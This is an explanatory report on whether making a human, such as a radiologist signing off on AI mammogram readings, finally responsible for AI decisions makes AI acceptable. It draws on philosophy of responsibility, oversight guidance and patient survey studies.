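# Human final responsibility for AI decisions: does it make AI socially acceptable?

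## What does it mean for a human to have final responsibility for an AI decision?

A person has final responsibility for an artificial intelligence (AI) decision when she has the last word on it and other people expect her to answer for it. Professions, legislators and companies offer this arrangement, in which software may make a proposal but a human decides, in response to worries about AI. The World Medical Association (2025), a federation of national doctors' organisations, says in its policy on medical AI that final responsibility for diagnosis and therapy "must always lie with the physician". The American Medical Association's delegates adopted similar policies, according to the trade journal Physicians Practice (2026). *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes how US policymakers are turning to the same safeguard in government.

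For example, software might analyse a woman's mammogram before any doctor opens the images and find nothing abnormal. A radiologist then looks at the images, agrees, and signs a report that the scan is clear. The clinic tells the woman that a doctor read her scan and decided she needs no further tests. *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)*, a 2026 consultation draft from the UK's Royal College of Radiologists, sets out much the same sequence. The AI analysis should be complete before the radiologist starts reading, and the radiologist issues the report and holds medicolegal responsibility for the interpretation whether or not AI took part.

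What the clinic told the woman is true, but it leaves out the software. The World Medical Association wants patients to hear about AI's part in their care where possible. She also can't tell from the clinic's statement whether the radiologist studied the images for ten minutes or glanced at the software's result and signed.

In this report, the radiologist is the reviewer, the person who approves, changes or rejects an AI output. If she had disagreed with the software and ordered more tests, that would have been an override. The company that developed and supplied the software is the provider, and the hospital that uses it is the deployer.

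### In the loop, on the loop, or neither

The woman's scan had a human in the loop because the AI output took effect only after a person had acted on it. With a human on the loop, the software would send out reports by itself, while a radiologist monitored them and could stop or rewrite one. Under full automation, the software would send out reports with nobody able to intervene.

Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that the real difference between a human in the loop and a human on the loop is causal, which the prepositions hide. A human in the loop is *constitutive*, meaning the process cannot produce an effective decision without her contribution. A human on the loop is *corrective*, because the process produces decisions by default and she can prevent, modify or override them. Baum and Laux compare the first position to a gate and the second to a switch. For example,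 if a radiologist goes home ill, the report waits for her if she is in the loop, but goes out without her if she is on the loop.

An older engineering scale of automation treats the two arrangements as neighbouring steps. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes within a limited time. Baum and Laux see a difference in kind between those levels, which matters in practice because some industries expect to move from one to the other. Interviewees in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed almost unanimously that human in the loop is the current default, and many expected a move to human on the loop as confidence in the systems grows.

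A person who can correct a process cannot always correct the decision at hand. Baum and Laux distinguish three cases by when oversight happens. A radiologist who watches reports as they go out can still change this woman's result. One who audits last month's reports can only improve results for later patients, and one who sets the software's thresholds in advance limits the possible results without looking at anyone's scan. Periodic review already occurs in practice, and *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study, classifies its own setting as such. To the woman, auditing past reports and setting thresholds in advance both look much like full automation, because nobody considered her case before the report reached her.

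The label also depends on which decision is meant. The Royal College's draft lets AI findings move urgent scans up the reading list as well as assist with the reading itself. A radiologist who signs every report may therefore be a gate for the diagnosis but not for the order of the queue, where software heavily influences who waits longest.

Baum and Laux conclude that a mandatory sign-off puts a human in the loop, however routine it is, but does not amount to human oversight. An overseer, in their sense, is systematically prepared and in a real position to monitor the process and intervene, so as to reduce its risks substantially. Someone who clicks "approve" on every case without judging any is part of the causal chain but is not overseeing it. A radiologist can fill both roles, but then she is checking a process that she also helps to run, and Baum and Laux suggest that a second person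 at some distance should review the overall pattern of results.

The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines oversight more broadly, as any active involvement in which a person monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. It calls the involvement meaningful when it improves the quality of decisions and is more than a formality. The World Medical Association's policy draws no firm line and is inconsistent as a result. Its definition of "physician-in-the-loop" requires a licensed physician to review every AI output before it affects care, but its preamble allows AI to perform some well-defined tasks independently under human accountability.

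A person can also be part of the causal chain without her judgement being her own. Baum and Laux ask whether she could in principle have reached the same judgement without the system. In breast screening, they suggest, she could, because the radiologist reads the image and the patient's history herself. A surgeon who sees tissue boundaries only through an AI-generated overlay could not. In practice, the radiologist's judgement may be less independent than this suggests. The Royal College wants trainees to be able to hide the AI's marks until they have formed their own view, because marks already on the image can anchor what they see.

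### Four things called responsibility

Suppose that the woman did have a tumour. To ask who was responsible is to ask at least four things.

| Kind of responsibility | The question | In the case of the missed tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Causing the outcome | What contributed to the harm? | The software's wrong result and the radiologist's signature |
| Having a role or duty | Whose job was it to prevent this? | The radiologist had to read the images; the hospital had to give her the means to do it |
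| Answering for the decision | Who owes the patient reasons? | The radiologist, if she made a judgement that she can explain |
| Being liable | Who must pay compensation or bear a penalty? | The radiologist, the hospital or the provider, depending on the law |

The division goes back to the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) apply it to AI in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* and set conditions for each kind of responsibility. The condition for causation is the loosest. Something is a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the harm. By that standard, a missed tumour has many causes, perhaps including the staffing plan. Software can be a cause and can have tasks, but on their account it cannot have duties, deserve blame or be liable, because it cannot choose to act otherwise and no legal system treats it as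 a person.

Porter and colleagues ask whether a role was assigned fairly. The task should be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the support available, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. If a hospital orders a radiologist to check every image and also to clear a list too long to check properly, her role fails the last two conditions. If she then misses a tumour, checking that image was still her duty, but the hospital assigned it unfairly.

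Answerability is the duty and ability to give reasons for a decision to the people it affects. In Porter and colleagues' scheme it belongs with moral responsibility, and signing off on the decision is not enough for it. The person must have helped cause the outcome, been able in practice to act differently, and been in a position to foresee what would follow. Blame also requires that she fell short of a duty or of the care that people owe each other. The radiologist who relied on the software without looking at the scan may well deserve blame for that, but she cannot explain to the patient why the scan seemed clear, because she never formed a view.

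It also matters whom the radiologist answers to. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) summarises the Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, which uses a similar list and treats responsibility as a relation between people. A radiologist can explain herself fully to the hospital's audit committee without telling the woman with the tumour anything.

Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty for it. Porter and colleagues list causation as a necessary condition for liability. This is true of negligence, where a breach of duty must have caused the harm, but not of all liability. An employer can owe compensation for an employee's wrong, and *What's my role?* (2024) notes that such vicarious responsibility does not require the responsible party to have helped cause the harm.

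Distinguishing these kinds of responsibility helps make sense of the World Medical Association's policy. It places final responsibility "always" on the physician, but also calls for liability in proportion to each party's role in design, deployment and use. These demands are compatible if responsibility is of more than one kind, since a doctor could answer to the patient while the provider pays part of the damages. Current practice is some way from this shared liability. In AI-assisted radiology, legal responsibility still rests largely with physicians (AJMC, 2026).

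Two further terms describe mismatches between these kinds of responsibility. A responsibility gap occurs when an AI causes harm and no person meets the usual conditions for being responsible. A moral crumple zone, M.C. Elish's term, is a human operator who takes the blame for a system they had little control over.

### What "a human decides" promises

Giving a human final responsibility for an AI decision implies three promises: the human will catch errors, someone will answer for the decision, and the person affected will be treated properly. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) complain that lawmakers who require a human rarely specify the human's purpose. The paper lists nine possible purposes, and each of the three promises corresponds to one or two of these.

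The promise about errors depends on what they call the corrective role, in which a person can notice a plain mistake, adjust a sound general rule to an unusual case, or counteract a bias. They illustrate the need for it with MIDAS. Michigan's unemployment agency used this system to accuse claimants of fraud and then seized tax refunds and wages, all without human involvement. A later audit found that 93 per cent of the system's accusations were wrong. The error rate was lower, but still 44 per cent, where a human had reviewed the case. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap does not show exactly how much the reviewers helped.

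The promise that someone will answer for an AI decision depends on the human reviewer's accountability role. Crootof and colleagues accept that a reviewer may legitimately bear responsibility if she has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. Her name at the foot of a report does not show that she had any of these. According to a 2025 contribution to Verfassungsblog, a forum on constitutional law, it is unclear more generally whether a person's mere presence brings accountability or is largely symbolic.

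Proper treatment is the hardest of the three to define. Some writers hold that letting a machine decide an important matter reduces a person to her data, and that a human decider shows her respect simply by being human. Crootof and colleagues find a weaker version more acceptable, in which the human protects the person's dignity by taking account of her circumstances, giving her reasons and hearing her objection. On the strong version, the radiologist's involvement has some value in itself, but on the weaker one it has little if the woman never learns the radiologist's name and has no way to question the report.

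Human final responsibility can mean that a person catches the AI's errors, that patients know who made the decision, that someone is liable for mistakes, or that someone listens to patients and explains the result. Any of these can hold while another fails. A radiologist may catch the software's error even if the hospital won't disclose who read the scan. Another may pay damages for the tumours she misses and still keep missing them. A doctor may listen to a patient and explain her result at length even though the result is wrong.

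Some of the remaining purposes on the list have little to do with the patient. A human may be there to slow the system down, to show that a regulator has done something, or to keep a job. Crootof and colleagues find it "entirely predictable" that the American Medical Association prefers the term "augmented" intelligence, and the World Medical Association says openly that this framing helps the profession's advocacy. A promise from a group with an interest in the matter can still be sound, but that interest is a reason to check the promise.

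Two failures of review threaten all three promises. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite evidence that it is wrong, or to miss what the system fails to flag. A radiologist may examine a mammogram in good faith and still miss a shadow because the software didn't mark it.

Nominal approval, or rubber-stamping, is approval by a reviewer who has the formal power to refuse but does not judge the decision independently. A radiologist who signs a batch of reports without opening the images has approved them only nominally.

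Data protection law classes a decision as solely automated if it is taken without meaningful human involvement. Under official EU guidance, organisations cannot avoid the rules on such decisions by "fabricating human involvement". The AEPD, Spain's data protection authority, quotes this passage in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*.

### Acceptance, acceptability and the claim to examine

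Acceptance means that people go along with a use of AI, even grudgingly, while acceptability means that they have good reason to. A woman accepts her scan result because she believes that a doctor examined the scan. If the doctor signed without looking, she still accepts the result but no longer has good reason to. People can also refuse a system that they would have good reason to use.

Taebi, in *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability*, observes that policymakers who weigh risky technologies tend to look at whether people accept them, and argues that they can miss ethical problems if they look only at that. For Scheer and Sonnberger, in *Addressing "the ones behind"*, acceptance of a technology also concerns the people and institutions accountable for it. When people ask who is accountable for a machine, the answer also bears on whether they should accept it.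 A reassuring answer becomes a problem when they cannot check it. The European Data Protection Supervisor warns that both deployers and affected people may wrongly assume that a human operator will always detect what goes wrong.

The case for final responsibility as a route to acceptance can now be set out as a chain:

1. People want a human to make the decision.
2. That human exercises control over it.
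3. When the decision goes wrong, blame and cost fall on the right party.
4. Therefore this use of AI deserves acceptance.

The opening claim is about attitudes, and surveys and experiments can test it. But people who want a human decider presumably want that person to actually decide, so what reviewers do in practice matters too. If they mostly just approve what the software proposes, the public gets a human decider in name only. Spatola makes this point about government, warning policymakers not to confuse human presence with human judgement.

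Control over a decision in turn helps justify blaming the reviewer for a mistake. It is much fairer to hold a radiologist to account for a missed tumour if she had the time and information to find it than if she had neither. But control does not settle who should pay for the harm. A reviewer may judge every case carefully and still have to pay costs that the provider should share, because its software failed in a way she could not have detected.

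Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion follows only if nothing else is badly wrong with the system. A conscientious radiologist cannot make up for software trained on images that the hospital had no right to use. Nor would the failure of a premise prove that the use of AI is unacceptable. Reliable testing, a working complaints procedure and a provider that compensates people for its errors might give people good reason to accept a system even if nobody signs off on its individual decisions.

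## Why would a responsible professional make AI acceptable?

If testing, complaints procedures and compensation might be enough to make an AI system acceptable, supporters of human final responsibility need to explain what a professional adds. They can argue that she gives people someone to blame, keeps a human in control, takes care because she has something to lose, owes patients reasons for decisions, or leads people to trust the software because they trust her profession. Some of these arguments justify much weaker requirements than having a professional sign every report.

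### Someone to blame

Suppose the software had sent the woman her mammogram result without a radiologist's involvement, and had missed her tumour. On the view Matthias (2004) defends in *The responsibility gap*, it may be that nobody deserves the blame. He holds that a person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, which requires that she knew the relevant facts and could choose between suitable alternatives in light of them.

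The operating manual of an ordinary machine transfers control from the manufacturer to the user by specifying how the machine will behave. The manual can be implicit, as it is for a candle. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle normally is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles do not ordinarily explode.

Nobody can write such a manual for a machine that learns. The programmer of conventional software can inspect and correct every line, but a neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights that nobody can interpret directly. Its developers find out how it behaves by testing it, and if it keeps learning in use, it changes after the tests. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses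 a costly meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented this. Knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best performance neither rules out the failure nor settles who is responsible for it.

This reasoning is weaker when a developer stops updating a mammogram-reading AI before release, because clinics then use the same version that was tested. The developer still can't predict which scans the AI will get wrong.

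Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, reaches a similar conclusion by ruling out each candidate for responsibility. He imagines an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could choose the wrong targets, and they control its later choices no more than parents control their grown children. The commanding officer isn't responsible in the way that a gunner who accepts the risk of stray shells is, if the weapon really selects its own targets. Punishing the weapon makes no sense because it can't suffer. Sparrow thinks a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, so he concludes that deploying such weapons would be wrong.

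Having a human make the final decision is meant to restore the missing knowledge and choice. If a radiologist checks the software's result against the images before the report goes out, nobody needs to be able to predict the software's results perfectly. Sparrow accepts that requiring human approval for every lethal decision would avoid the problem he describes for a while, but he expects the pace of combat to force the human out of the decision.

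He also sees that making the final decision may not be enough. A fighter pilot may decide whether to fire by looking at icons that an AI system has produced from radar data and labelled friend or foe. If the label is wrong, the pilot lacks the knowledge to decide well. A radiologist who reads only the software's summary has the same problem.

Matthias raises a different worry, using the example of a system that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images and is designed for places with no senior pathologist. He writes that having an expert verify each diagnosis would be the "trivial solution", but that if every machine could have an expert to control it, nobody would need the machine. That goes too far, since a hospital might want software to catch what a tired radiologist overlooks. But where the software's main benefit is saving experts' time, fully checking every result uses up much of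 the time saved.

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that no such gap exists. As Danaher (2022) summarises the argument in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, if we can trace the harm to human beings, they are responsible, and if we can't, the demand for a culprit was a mistake. People don't look for a culprit when lightning strikes a barn. Matthias himself accepts that society sometimes bears the loss from an accident, as it would if a remotely controlled Mars vehicle fell into a hole during a sandstorm.

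This is partly right. *Find the Gap*, a paper that shares part of Tigard's view, points out that people constantly hold one another responsible despite patchy knowledge and imperfect control. If it is correct, incomplete knowledge or control can't by itself remove responsibility. But software, unlike lightning, is there because a company sold it and a hospital chose to install it, and both expected to benefit. Tigard would respond to failures with measures against designers, programmers or users, or by improving the technology. *Mele's Digital Zygote*, a paper on developers' responsibility for neural networks, replies that repairing a network after it malfunctions does nothing about the risk that developers will release unsafe products.

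People disagree partly because they treat the gap as a single thing, although explanation, blame and compensation can each be missing separately. For example, an insurance fund could compensate the woman with the missed tumour without giving her anyone to blame. A European Commission report on autonomous vehicles, which Danaher describes, adds two gaps that arise before any harm occurs. In one, nobody has a duty to prevent the harm, and in the other, nobody is inclined to take responsibility.

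The radiologist might volunteer to take responsibility. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could write a "blank check", accepting responsibility for what autonomous robots do. Professional promises of final responsibility often look like this. Consent makes it less unfair to blame a person for what she couldn't control, if she was free to refuse. An employee whose job depends on signing may not be free to refuse, and she may end up as a moral crumple zone. A promise made in advance also gives the radiologist no information about the scan in front of her.

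Danaher accepts that responsibility gaps exist and argues that some are welcome. His argument concerns tragic choices, in which two obligations conflict and a person who meets one still wrongs somebody by failing to meet the other. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients who need it faces such a choice. She can persuade herself that there is no real conflict, accept the burden of choosing, or pass that burden to someone else. A machine feels no guilt, so delegating the decision to it spares everyone the burden, but only if people don't insist on blaming a person afterwards.

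In a book that Danaher discusses, the philosopher Di Nucci objects that managers who let a machine allocate a hospital's money are as responsible for the result as if they had allocated it themselves. Danaher replies that delegating can be blameless even when the outcome is painful. Two farmers who take a quarrel over a field to an arbitrator, for example, do not make her ruling themselves. Danaher concedes that organisations could call a choice tragic to hide their own part in it. He wants open deliberation before anyone delegates, and social insurance for people the system harms.

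Danaher's argument has little bearing on the woman's diagnosis. Whether she has a tumour is a question of fact, and a radiologist who looks for one isn't sacrificing one patient to another. The argument applies more to the order in which scans are read, because moving one woman up the list moves another down. So it gives a hospital some reason to let software order the queue, but hardly any to remove the radiologist from diagnosis.

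### Someone in control

A second line of defence starts from control and treats responsibility as its result. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, develop it from the debate about weapons, where many states had agreed that humans should keep "meaningful" control without saying what that was. They borrow from a theory on which people can be responsible for actions that have ordinary causes, so long as they have the right kind of rational control over them. From this they derive two conditions that any autonomous system must meet:

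- *Tracking*: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
- *Tracing*: it is always possible to trace the outcome back to at least one human along the chain of design and operation.

Two women may have mammograms that look equally clear, although one of them has told her doctor about a lump. Any doctor would regard the lump as a reason to investigate further, so a clinic that tracks doctors' reasons will treat the two women differently. But if the software analyses only the images, and the radiologist signs both reports without opening either record, both women will receive the same reassuring letter, whatever their records contain. The radiologist is in the loop, but her reasons have no influence on the result.

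The signature appears to do better on tracing, since it identifies a person. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that someone can contribute to an outcome by a deliberate act and still lack meaningful control, if she can't appreciate the system's real capabilities or respond suitably in the circumstances. If the software often misses tumours in dense breast tissue and nobody has told the radiologist, an investigator can trace a missed tumour to her, but she won't have understood and accepted the risk. The investigator would then have to look for someone who knew about the weakness and kept quiet, and there may be no such person. A signature can therefore fail both conditions, even if the radiologist signed in good faith.

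This doesn't obviously make the professional necessary. The outcome may trace to a human anywhere along the chain, so a developer who built the software to take account of reported lumps and a manager who understood its limits might satisfy both conditions with no radiologist present. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want to combine high levels of autonomy with human control. However, they call their conditions necessary and don't claim that meeting them is always enough.

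The best argument for keeping the professional is that designers can make software respond only to considerations they thought of, and a doctor who knows her patient may notice one they didn't. This is a good reason to keep her as long as it remains true and the clinic gives her the patient's record and the time to read it.

### Someone with something to lose

A radiologist who signs a report risks her licence, her reputation and perhaps her money if it is wrong, while software has none of these to lose. That risk gives her a reason to check the report carefully, which benefits patients even if they never find out who she is.

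The argument assumes that the professional can be careful and that her care changes the outcome. Matthias lists situations in which a person can't usefully supervise a machine, such as when it has information she lacks or handles too many variables too quickly for her to follow. Threatening her with penalties in those situations makes her anxious but no more accurate. And if she spots the tumour but the hospital has no appointments for further tests, her careful report does little for the patient.

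Even where both assumptions hold, the incentive may be weak. Suppose, to invent some figures, that the software misses a tumour in one scan out of 1,000, and that careful reading catches half of those misses but takes three minutes longer than a glance. Careful reading then prevents one missed tumour in every 2,000 scans and takes an extra 100 hours. A purely selfish radiologist would read carefully only if she expected a missed tumour to be worse for her than losing 100 hours. In general, if the software misses a tumour in a fraction *p* of scans, and careful reading catches a fraction *q* of those misses and takes extra time *c* per scan, then her expected loss from each miss must be worth more to her than *c*/(*pq*) of her time. That expected loss must account for the chance that nobody discovers the mistake.

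Because the formula divides by *p*, the threshold in the example rises from 100 hours to 1,000 if the software becomes ten times more accurate. Patients are safer overall, but the radiologist has less reason to check, and catching the remaining errors depends on her checking. Raising the penalty can also distort her judgement. If a missed tumour may end her career and a needless biopsy has no consequences for her, she will order too many biopsies.

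Few radiologists think like this. They also act from habit, pride and concern for their patients, and holding them responsible may strengthen those motives. *Find the Gap* draws on the philosophers Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer, who justify holding people responsible partly because it helps make them responsible agents. The incentive argument therefore doesn't depend on selfishness alone, though whether sanctions do make professionals more careful is an empirical question.

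If having something to lose improves decisions, however, the provider and the hospital should have something to lose as well as the radiologist. The provider can lower *p* for every hospital at once, which no radiologist can do, and the hospital decides how many scans the radiologist must read in an hour. If a promise that the doctor takes final responsibility frees the provider and the hospital from theirs, it could weaken the incentive where it would do the most good.

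### Someone who owes an answer

Sparrow thinks that respect for the dead in war entitles their relatives to know who was responsible and what that person's reasons were. A woman whose tumour went undetected and a man refused a bank loan have a similar claim. On this view, people may accept an unwelcome or even mistaken decision if the person responsible will face them and explain it.

Such an exchange involves more than information. *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* describes how people who have suffered harm express their reactions to get a response from someone, such as an apology or a change in behaviour. A chatbot can give a fluent explanation and say it is sorry. But *Should Care Robots Answer*, a paper on robots in nursing and care, counts sincerity and an orientation towards moral standards among the requirements for answering morally, and it is doubtful that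 an apology from today's software has either.

Aziz Huq, a law professor, challenges this argument in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) because he doubts that humans make better decisions than machines. If they do not, a right to a human decision might leave people with worse decisions and no benefit except that a human made them. The woman would probably prefer an accurate result from software to a sympathetic explanation of a missed tumour.

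Human explanations are also less reliable than the argument implies. Tigard observes that mentally competent adults often fail to give adequate reasons for what they do. A doctor who has followed the software's recommendation may find this even harder, because she has to explain a judgement that wasn't really hers. *Owning Decisions*, which deals with AI decision support, distinguishes between whether someone is to blame and whether a decision is attributable to her at all.

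The reasons people give for a decision can also hide how they made it. Danaher recalls the dispute over COMPAS, software that scores how likely US defendants are to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that it wrongly rated black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. Later analyses showed that no decision procedure can satisfy every plausible standard of fairness at once. Judges face the same conflict, but a judge can settle it without anyone noticing, perhaps even herself. Defenders of algorithms argue that programming a system forces people to state the trade-off openly. Danaher agrees that it can, but points out that engineers can also build systems as opaque as a judge.

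It would also be unfair to compare AI with an ideal doctor. When Sparrow later argued that autonomous weapons fail to show respect for the enemy, *Robots and Respect* (2016) replied that they are no different in this way from weapons that armies already accept. Similarly, if two radiologists read a woman's screening scan without any software and she then receives a standard letter, she hasn't had a conversation with anyone either.

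The remaining argument is that people can question a decision and have someone reconsider it. The woman can tell a doctor about the lump, and the doctor can look again. The doctor can do this even if she explains herself badly and is no more accurate than the software on average, because she now has information that the software didn't have. But she doesn't have to be the doctor who signed the report, and no doctor has to have signed it. Answerability therefore supports having a reachable human who can reopen decisions at least as strongly as it supports having a human approve every one.

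### Trust borrowed from the profession

Hardly any patient can judge an AI system or a radiologist. People trust doctors because medical schools train them, regulators can strike them off and insurers cover them. When a doctor uses software and signs the result, a patient can trust the doctor to judge the software. Surveys can show whether patients do this, but whether their trust is justified depends on what the profession knows about the software.

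Medicine already relies on borrowed trust of this kind. A doctor who orders a blood test usually can't explain the chemistry of the laboratory's machine in detail. She is still right to rely on it, and the patient is right to rely on her, if technicians regularly check the machine against samples with known values and she knows what the test tends to miss. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke similarly replies to Sparrow that the problem of who is responsible for autonomous weapons can be solved within the military chain of command. Someone in a hospital's hierarchy could likewise have the job of knowing how the software fails.

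However, the medical profession built its safeguards for human mistakes. A regulator can protect future patients by removing a careless radiologist. But if the same software makes the same mistake in 200 hospitals, each hospital may see only one or two missed tumours, which look like bad luck, and disciplining the doctors who signed the reports would not fix the software. Training is limited too, because years of reading scans teach a radiologist what tumours look like but not which ones a particular product misses, and that may change with an update.

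Her own record also becomes weaker evidence. Twenty years of reading scans and rarely missing anything would be an excellent reason to trust her judgement, but only a modest reason to trust a report where she agreed with an analysis done mostly by software.

Patients who trust the software because they trust their doctor are justified if radiologists learn where it fails, if someone compares its results with what later happened to patients, and if that person can have it corrected or withdrawn. Without those checks, the doctor has no good way of knowing whether the software she vouches for is reliable. Her insurer loses money when she is wrong, but it sets its premiums from past claims. If most of those claims date from before the software arrived, the insurer's willingness to cover her shows confidence in her rather than in the software.

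## Do people accept AI more readily when a human decides?

Very few Americans want AI to make important decisions about people on its own, and about half don't want it involved in them at all. Researchers led by Rutgers University surveyed 5,154 US adults between 5 July and 1 August 2026 for the National AI Opinion Monitor. The university's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one in ten would let AI decide "without human supervision" who should get a job, a loan, a college place, parole or earlier medical treatment. For hiring, 34 per cent would let AI assist but not make the final decision, and for parole 26 per cent would. Between 45 and 54 per cent, depending on the decision, would rule out AI altogether.

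Giving a human the final say therefore widens acceptance. If everyone who would let AI decide would also let it assist, between 34 and 44 per cent accept AI in hiring when a human has the final say, compared with fewer than 10 per cent when AI does. But about half the public remains unpersuaded. The case for human final responsibility assumes that people want a human to make the decision, and nearly everyone in the survey seems to want this. Many of them, however, want the human to decide without AI, so having a manager approve the software's shortlist doesn't meet their demand.

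The researchers used a commercial online sample rather than a random one. They weighted it to match the population, but people who avoid online surveys may think differently. The phrase "without human supervision" is also imprecise, since a person on the loop supervises AI without making the decisions. And a poll can't show whether promising that a human will decide changes anyone's mind. To test that, researchers have to describe the same system differently to similar groups of people and compare their reactions.

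### Promising that a human is involved

In *The importance of the assurance that "humans are still in the decision loop"* (2021), Naomi Aoki of the University of Tokyo used an online experiment to test whether assuring people that humans remain involved in AI-assisted decisions affects their trust. According to *Support for AI in Public Administration* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2026), explicitly giving people in Japan this assurance led to a statistically significant increase in their trust in the outcomes. This means chance is an unlikely explanation for the increase, which may still be small.

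Aoki measured the effect of an assurance, which can work whether or not it is true. A clinic could give the woman with the mammogram the same assurance even if the radiologist had never opened her images.

The reason for this preference is clearer in medicine. *Resistance to medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni and Bonezzi, 2019) attributes patients' reluctance to "uniqueness neglect", the worry that AI is less able than a human to allow for a person's particular characteristics and circumstances. People who thought of themselves as more unusual resisted medical AI more strongly. The worry disappeared when AI only supported a human provider's decision, but also when the researchers presented the AI's care as personalised or asked people about care for somebody else.

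So involving a doctor was one of several remedies that worked, and a reassuring description of the software was another. NYU Stern, the business school where Bonezzi is a professor, recommends both increasing the "perceived personalization" of AI care and having physicians verify and endorse its recommendations. This may be sound advice for winning patients over, but patients can respond to an endorsement without knowing how carefully the physician verified the recommendation.

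The preference for a human also depends on how well the AI performs. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalysed the data and found that people preferred the human only when the human and the AI had performed equally well in the past. When people knew that the AI had performed better, they clearly preferred it. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020), in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute*, replied that they had claimed only that people resist AI when all else is equal, and that patients weigh this resistance against other considerations. The two positions therefore differ little. If patients make such trade-offs, it would be useful to know how much they value having a human decide.

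### A doctor's last word against a more accurate AI

In *Diverse patients’ attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, Robertson, Woods and colleagues (2023) asked 2,675 US adults in early 2021 to imagine that they might have leukaemia or sleep apnoea. In the scenario, their family doctor offered to send them either to a specialist or to a clinic where a nurse would draw blood and AI would do all the analysis. The researchers randomly varied eight details of the story. After weighting to match the US population, 47.1 per cent chose the AI clinic.

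Accuracy had the largest effect of the eight. When the family doctor said that studies had proven the AI more accurate than specialists, the odds of choosing it rose by 48 per cent, which would raise a 47 per cent share to about 57 per cent. The odds rose by 27 per cent if the clinic promised a 45-minute interview with a trained counsellor, and by 25 per cent if the doctor presented the AI clinic as her usual recommendation.

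In half of the stories, the family doctor also promised to explain the results and incorporate them into her "ultimate opinion" on what to do next. In the other half, the patient would receive a diagnosis and instructions in an online message. Robertson and colleagues expected the promise to make people more willing to choose AI, but it had no significant effect. The odds ratio was 0.88, where 1 means no effect. The standard error implies a range of roughly 0.74 to 1.05, so any benefit is probably small.

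This result counts against the view that giving a doctor the final say removes distrust of AI, but the test had a weakness. The family doctor made the same promise about the specialist's results, so the promise may have made both options more attractive without changing the choice between them. Patients may also doubt that a family doctor could correct a mistaken leukaemia diagnosis, whether the AI or the specialist made it. The counsellor had no say in the diagnosis but still raised the uptake of AI, so part of what people want from a human may be someone to listen to them rather than someone to decide.

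The experiment also gives mixed support to the idea that patients trust software because they trust their doctor. The doctor's recommendation persuaded people, and in preliminary interviews with 24 patients, nearly all said they would rely heavily on their physicians when deciding whether to use AI. But respondents who trusted their own healthcare provider more were no more likely to choose the AI clinic, while those who trusted AI companies more were considerably more likely to choose it. This comparison was not experimental, and because the alternative to the AI clinic was another doctor, people with a high opinion of doctors had good reason to choose the alternative.

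AI involvement can lower people's opinion of a result even when a doctor takes part. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* presented 2,280 people with scenarios in which patients received medical advice. The advice was identical, but it was labelled as coming from AI, a human physician or both. People rated advice labelled "human + AI" as significantly less reliable and less empathetic than advice labelled "human".

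A hospital could therefore lose some trust by disclosing that it uses AI. The clinic that told the woman a doctor had read her scan may have been more persuasive because it left out the AI. In the Rutgers survey, however, 76 per cent wanted companies to disclose when AI makes decisions about customers, and similar shares wanted employers and schools to disclose when they use AI to evaluate people. Fewer than 6 per cent disagreed with any of these requirements.

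### What hospital patients prefer

The largest patient survey shows a strong preference for a doctor who works with AI and has the last word. Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, analysed questionnaires from 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries. They asked patients to suppose that AI was about as accurate as doctors and then to choose among five ways of making a diagnosis:

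| Arrangement | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| Physicians alone | 6.6% |
| Physicians and AI together, physicians decide | 72.9% |
| Physicians and AI together, equal authority | 13.6% |
| Physicians and AI together, AI decides | 2.5% |
| AI alone | 4.4% |

Hardly any of these patients wanted to exclude AI, compared with about half of the Rutgers respondents. The questions differ enough to explain much of the gap. Busch and colleagues asked about diagnosis and told patients to assume that the AI was accurate. Rutgers asked about decisions such as who gets a job or parole, and did not tell respondents to assume accuracy. Someone may think that AI can recognise a tumour but should not decide whether a prisoner gets parole. People who pick up a questionnaire about AI in a waiting room may also be more interested in it than most.

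Many patients who would rather have a doctor decide would apparently accept a decision made by AI. In the same survey, only 6.9 per cent preferred an arrangement in which AI decides, but 42.9 per cent said they would trust a highly accurate AI to make a vital decision for them. Sicker patients were less willing. Among those who rated their health as very good, 50.4 per cent would trust AI with a vital decision, compared with 26 per cent of those in very poor health. This may be because patients who expect to need such decisions soon see more to lose.

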